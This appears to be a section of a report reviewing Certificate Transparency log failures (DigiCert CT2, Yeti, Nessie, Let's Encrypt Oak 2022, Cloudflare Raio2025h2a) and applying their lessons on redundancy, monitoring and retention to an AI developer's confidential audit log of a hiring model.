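In May 2020, an intruder broke into the servers of CT2, an old DigiCert log, through a flaw in Salt, a program for controlling many machines. The flaw let strangers send commands without logging in, and Salt's control server was open to the internet. *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020) explains that the intruder could have retrieved the log's signing key from that server. The intruder had made no effort to hide and seemed unaware of the key, but DigiCert could not prove that the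 key was safe, so it assumed the key had been stolen.

Rowley identified the last checkpoint from before the break-in and advised people to distrust everything after it. Entries under that checkpoint remained reliable because outsiders already held its root. DigiCert's other logs ran on separate infrastructure and kept working.

Chrome retired DigiCert's Log Server 2 (CT2). O'Brien (2020), in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, notes that Chrome can't distinguish an accident from misconduct, so it responds to both in nearly the same way. Rejecting the log outright, including its old signatures, would have made millions of certificates fail.

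Operators have also mishandled keys when no intruder was involved. In 2016, according to Ayer, one operator reused a log's key for a test log, so the same key signed two different trees. In March 2023, the operator of a log called Sabre installed a misconfigured key during an upgrade and did not notice for almost a day. Ristić (2023), in *Sabre CT Log Issued Invalid SCTs*, reports that some certificate authorities, the companies that issue certificates, put the log's invalid signatures into certificates without checking them.

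### Databases that lost entries

Yeti had a separate log for each year in which certificates expire. In September 2022, DigiCert's engineers were preparing to move the logs to new database servers when someone sent a delete command to every server, old and new. Rowley (2022) says in *Yeti CT log database issue* that the engineers noticed at once, but the command had already finished. They restored the nearly empty logs for 2024 and 2025 within hours. The 2023 log came back missing five certificates, an error DigiCert later corrected, and the 2022 log was too large to recover. Google had a mirror, but it had fallen behind. Chrome retired the logs for 2022 and 2023, as DeBlasio (2022) announced in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*.

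DigiCert's next failures, in 2025, developed more slowly. The database behind Nessie2025 could perform 10,000 disk operations a second but needed at least 20,000. As the database fell behind, the log never added some entries to its tree, although it had returned signed promises to include them. DeBlasio (2025) reports in *Retiring DigiCert Nessie2025 in Chrome* that Chrome's auditing found several of these broken promises.

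DigiCert's monitoring had raised alarms for days before anyone acted. Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, attributes the delay to too many alarms, gaps in training and uncertainty about who was responsible.

By then Yeti2025 held 1.25 billion entries, and DigiCert had never tested its software beyond a billion. In April, the database could no longer keep up, mainly because monitors were downloading entries. DigiCert paused new submissions, added twelve database servers and reopened the log in early May (Blevins, 2025, *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues*). The log still suffered unrecoverable errors, and Chrome retired it in July (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*).

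The strangest case concerns Oak 2022, a log run by the certificate authority Let's Encrypt. Its database was approaching a size limit of 16 terabytes, as Let's Encrypt's *2021-12-08 Oak CT Log Database Migration Post-mortem* (2021) explains, so engineers split it up. The migration tool failed to copy some rows. Gable (2022), in *Oak 2022*, reconstructs what happened next:

1. Let's Encrypt's own monitoring program resubmitted old certificates as a test. Normally the log recognises a duplicate and adds nothing.
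2. The rows for some certificates were missing, so the log accepted them as new and gave them new timestamps.
3. The database identified each row by its certificate alone. The old positions in the log therefore began to point to the new rows and to return the wrong timestamps.
4. Engineers then restored the missing rows but skipped these, because they no longer appeared to be missing.

The log returned 370 corrupted entries for more than three months, until outsiders noticed in March 2022. Most monitors had read the entries only once, when they were new. The damage was reversible because the tree still contained the correct hashes and Google's mirror still had the original entries, which Let's Encrypt copied back.

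### Which failures a proof would have prevented

A failure better suited to formal verification appeared in July 2025 in Raio2025h2a, a new Cloudflare log. Valenta (2025), in *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, explains that the program had to reload its last good state after a failed write to storage. A code change made it reload immediately but did not handle a failed reload, so two brief storage errors in a row let the log continue with part of its data missing. Tests covered recovery in the underlying library, but the bug was in the code that called it, much like the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found around verified systems. Cloudflare withdrew the log before any browser had accepted it.

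| Incident | Would a proof about the log's software have helped? | Another safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Yeti2022, flipped hash | No, because the theorem assumes that the hardware works | Recompute the root on a second machine before signing |
| Nessie2024, flipped entry | No, for the same reason | Compare the entry with the submitted certificate before signing |
| CT2, exposed key | No, because the flaw was in Salt | Keep the key in a device that never releases it |
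| Yeti, deleted files | No, because the command bypassed the log's software | Keep a backup that the same command can't reach |
| Nessie2025 and Yeti2025, overload | Partly: it could forbid promises for unsaved entries but could not speed up the database | Refuse new entries when storage falls behind |
| Oak 2022, wrong timestamps | Partly: it could forbid two positions from sharing a row, but the migration tool would need its own proof | Regularly reread the whole log |
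| Raio2025h2a, missing data | Yes, if the theorem covered failed reads and writes | Make storage fail on purpose during tests |

Ayer recommends that a log return its signed promise only after storing a checkpoint that covers the entry. An overloaded log would then slow down instead of losing entries. He also recommends replacing databases with simple files and using software that detects mistakes such as a reused key. He estimates that these changes would have prevented 12 to 18 of the 23 failures. A proof could help enforce the first recommendation, because "no promise before storage" is a precise property of the program. But most of the benefit comes from the simpler design, which developers can adopt without a proof.

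### Why web users were mostly unharmed

Chrome requires a certificate that lasts up to 180 days to carry signed promises from two logs, and a longer-lasting one to carry three. The promises must come from at least two different operators. Only one of the logs has to be in good standing when the browser checks, so the certificate normally keeps working if one log fails. When Yeti2022 failed, Ayer counted seven earlier log failures, none of which had affected web users.

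Sabre's invalid signatures were an exception. SSLMate's *Why Your Website Is Failing With ERR_CERTIFICATE_TRANSPARENCY_REQUIRED (March 2023 Edition)* (2023) found certificates without enough valid promises. Some affected websites still worked because their host, Cloudflare, added promises from other logs. The spare promises protected users only where somebody had checked them or added more.

Outsiders also found many of the faults. Ayer reported those in Yeti2022, Nessie2024 and Raio2025h2a, and Google warned DigiCert about missed deadlines in March 2025. Stradling (2026) recounts in *Elephant2026h1 outage yesterday (2026-03-24)* that, a year later, Chrome's team told another operator, Sectigo, that one of its logs had fallen below 99% availability.

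The operators' own monitors did worse. DigiCert's monitoring raised alarms that nobody acted on, Cloudflare's recorded the missing data without alerting anyone, and Let's Encrypt's monitor submitted most of the duplicates that corrupted Oak 2022.

### What an AI developer's log lacks

The hiring developer could run the same software as these logs and still have almost none of their protection:

| What protects web users | The hiring developer's internal log |
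|---|---|
| Each certificate has promises from at least two operators | The developer runs the only log |
| Browsers reject certificates that lack these promises | The model runs whether or not entry 8 exists |
| Anyone can download the entries | The entries are confidential |
| Outsiders regularly recompute the roots | The auditor arrives after a year |
| Google tests each log and can remove it from Chrome's list | Nobody tests the log between audits |
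| After a log fails, the certificate still exists and its owner can log it again | The training run is over, and a new entry can't show when it took place |

Certificate authorities also keep private audit logs, which resemble the developer's log more closely. In April 2026, an authority called Certainly tested its capacity by issuing about 300 certificates a second. The operating system's logging channel overflowed, and 5,868 certificates lost some or all of their audit entries. djeffery (2026), in *Certainly*, says the company discovered this during its annual audit. All but one of the affected certificates came from the test, but a busy AI service could lose records of real decisions in the same way.

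Google Trust Services, another authority, failed to record a single authorisation in July 2025. Its repair was to write the audit entry before updating the database (GTS, 2025). An AI developer can likewise let a deployment proceed only after the log has confirmed entry 8. This would also give the developer a reason to notice when the log stops working.

### The arithmetic of redundancy

Some invented figures show how much one verified part can contribute. Suppose a log depends on its software, hardware, database, signing key and administrators, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a year. If any failure ruins the log, the total risk is at most:

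1% + 1% + 1% + 1% + 1% = 5%

This limit holds even if the failures are related. If they are independent, the risk is 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 4.9%. A proof that eliminated every software failure would still leave a risk of up to 4%.

A second log can do much more. If each of two independent logs has a 2% chance of failing in a year, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. The calculation breaks down if one administrator or one key can ruin both:

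| Arrangement | Chance of losing every log in a year |
|---|---|
| One log | 2% |
| Two logs with nothing in common | 0.04% |
| Two logs, where a shared administrator accounts for half of each log's risk | About 1% |
| Two logs, where all the risk comes from a shared administrator or key | 2% |

In the third row, the administrator ruins both logs with 1% probability, and two separate failures add only about 0.01%. The second log therefore halves the risk instead of dividing it by fifty. DigiCert's delete command was this kind of shared cause, since it reached every copy of the data at once.

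More logs also mean more keys to steal. If the auditor accepts an entry that appears in either of two logs, a forger needs only one of the two keys. With a 1% chance of theft for each key, the risk of forgery rises from 1% to about 2%. The auditor could instead use three logs and require an entry to appear in at least two. If the logs are independent, the chance that too few logs survive is about 0.12%, and the chance that a thief obtains two keys is about 0.03%. Both are well below the figures for a single log.

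Quick repairs reduce the risk further. If one of two independent logs fails and someone rebuilds it from the other within 30 days, the entries are lost only if the second log fails during that time. This lowers the yearly risk of loss from 0.04% to about 0.007%.

### Operating rules

A hardware security module, a device that signs on request but does not release its key, would have made theft of CT2's key much less likely. But an intruder who controlled the server could still have asked the module to sign false checkpoints. The developer should therefore keep the module out of reach of the tools that manage its other machines, and require two people to approve any change of key. Test logs need their own keys. After every change, someone outside the team that made it should check a fresh signature. This check would have exposed Sabre's mistake within minutes.

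Two logs should have separate administrators, and no account should be able to delete data from both. The logs should also be on separate storage. Sectigo's *Data loss/corruption, but database recovery in progress* (2023) describes a certificate search service that kept its main database and its replica on one storage array. After maintenance on the array, the engineers thought it highly likely that both databases had lost or corrupted data.

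Logs that share software can also fail together. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, explains that when Chrome began to accept a new type of log, it still required one promise from a log of the older type, in case the new programs all failed at once. A developer with two logs could run a different server program on each for the same reason.

A mirror is useful only if it is complete and up to date, so its operator should measure how far behind it is and compare its root with every new checkpoint. Mirroring confidential entries is harder but possible. If the developer encrypts each entry before logging it, and the tree contains hashes of the encrypted versions, an outside company can store everything and recompute the root without reading any of it. The developer must also leave a copy of the decryption key with someone else, or no one will be able to read the mirrored entries if the developer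 loses its own copy.

Certificate logs are a poor model for retention because their operators close them soon after the certificates expire. DigiCert planned to switch off a group of old logs in June 2026, and an outsider, Filippo Valsorda, had to ask it to archive the ones that nobody had yet captured (Roos (2026), in *DigiCert*). Valsorda had closed his own log in January and left its archive available for download (Valsorda (2026), in *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*). The hiring developer's contract with its auditor should set a retention period for the entries and for the datasets behind them, since the European minimum for logs is only six months. It should also require a trial restoration every year, because people often discover that a backup is incomplete only when they need it.

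Finally, somebody outside the developer needs to be paid to monitor the log. On the web, Google and companies like Ayer's have their own reasons to do this work, but nobody has a similar reason to watch one company's hiring model. The watcher should reread old entries as well as new ones. Let's Encrypt's engineers scanned 160 million entries of Oak 2022 in less than eight hours, so a monthly scan is practical even for a large log. The watcher can also submit test records at random times and check that they appear. The contract should name the person at the developer who must respond to an alarm, and set a deadline after which the watcher reports the alarm to the auditor.
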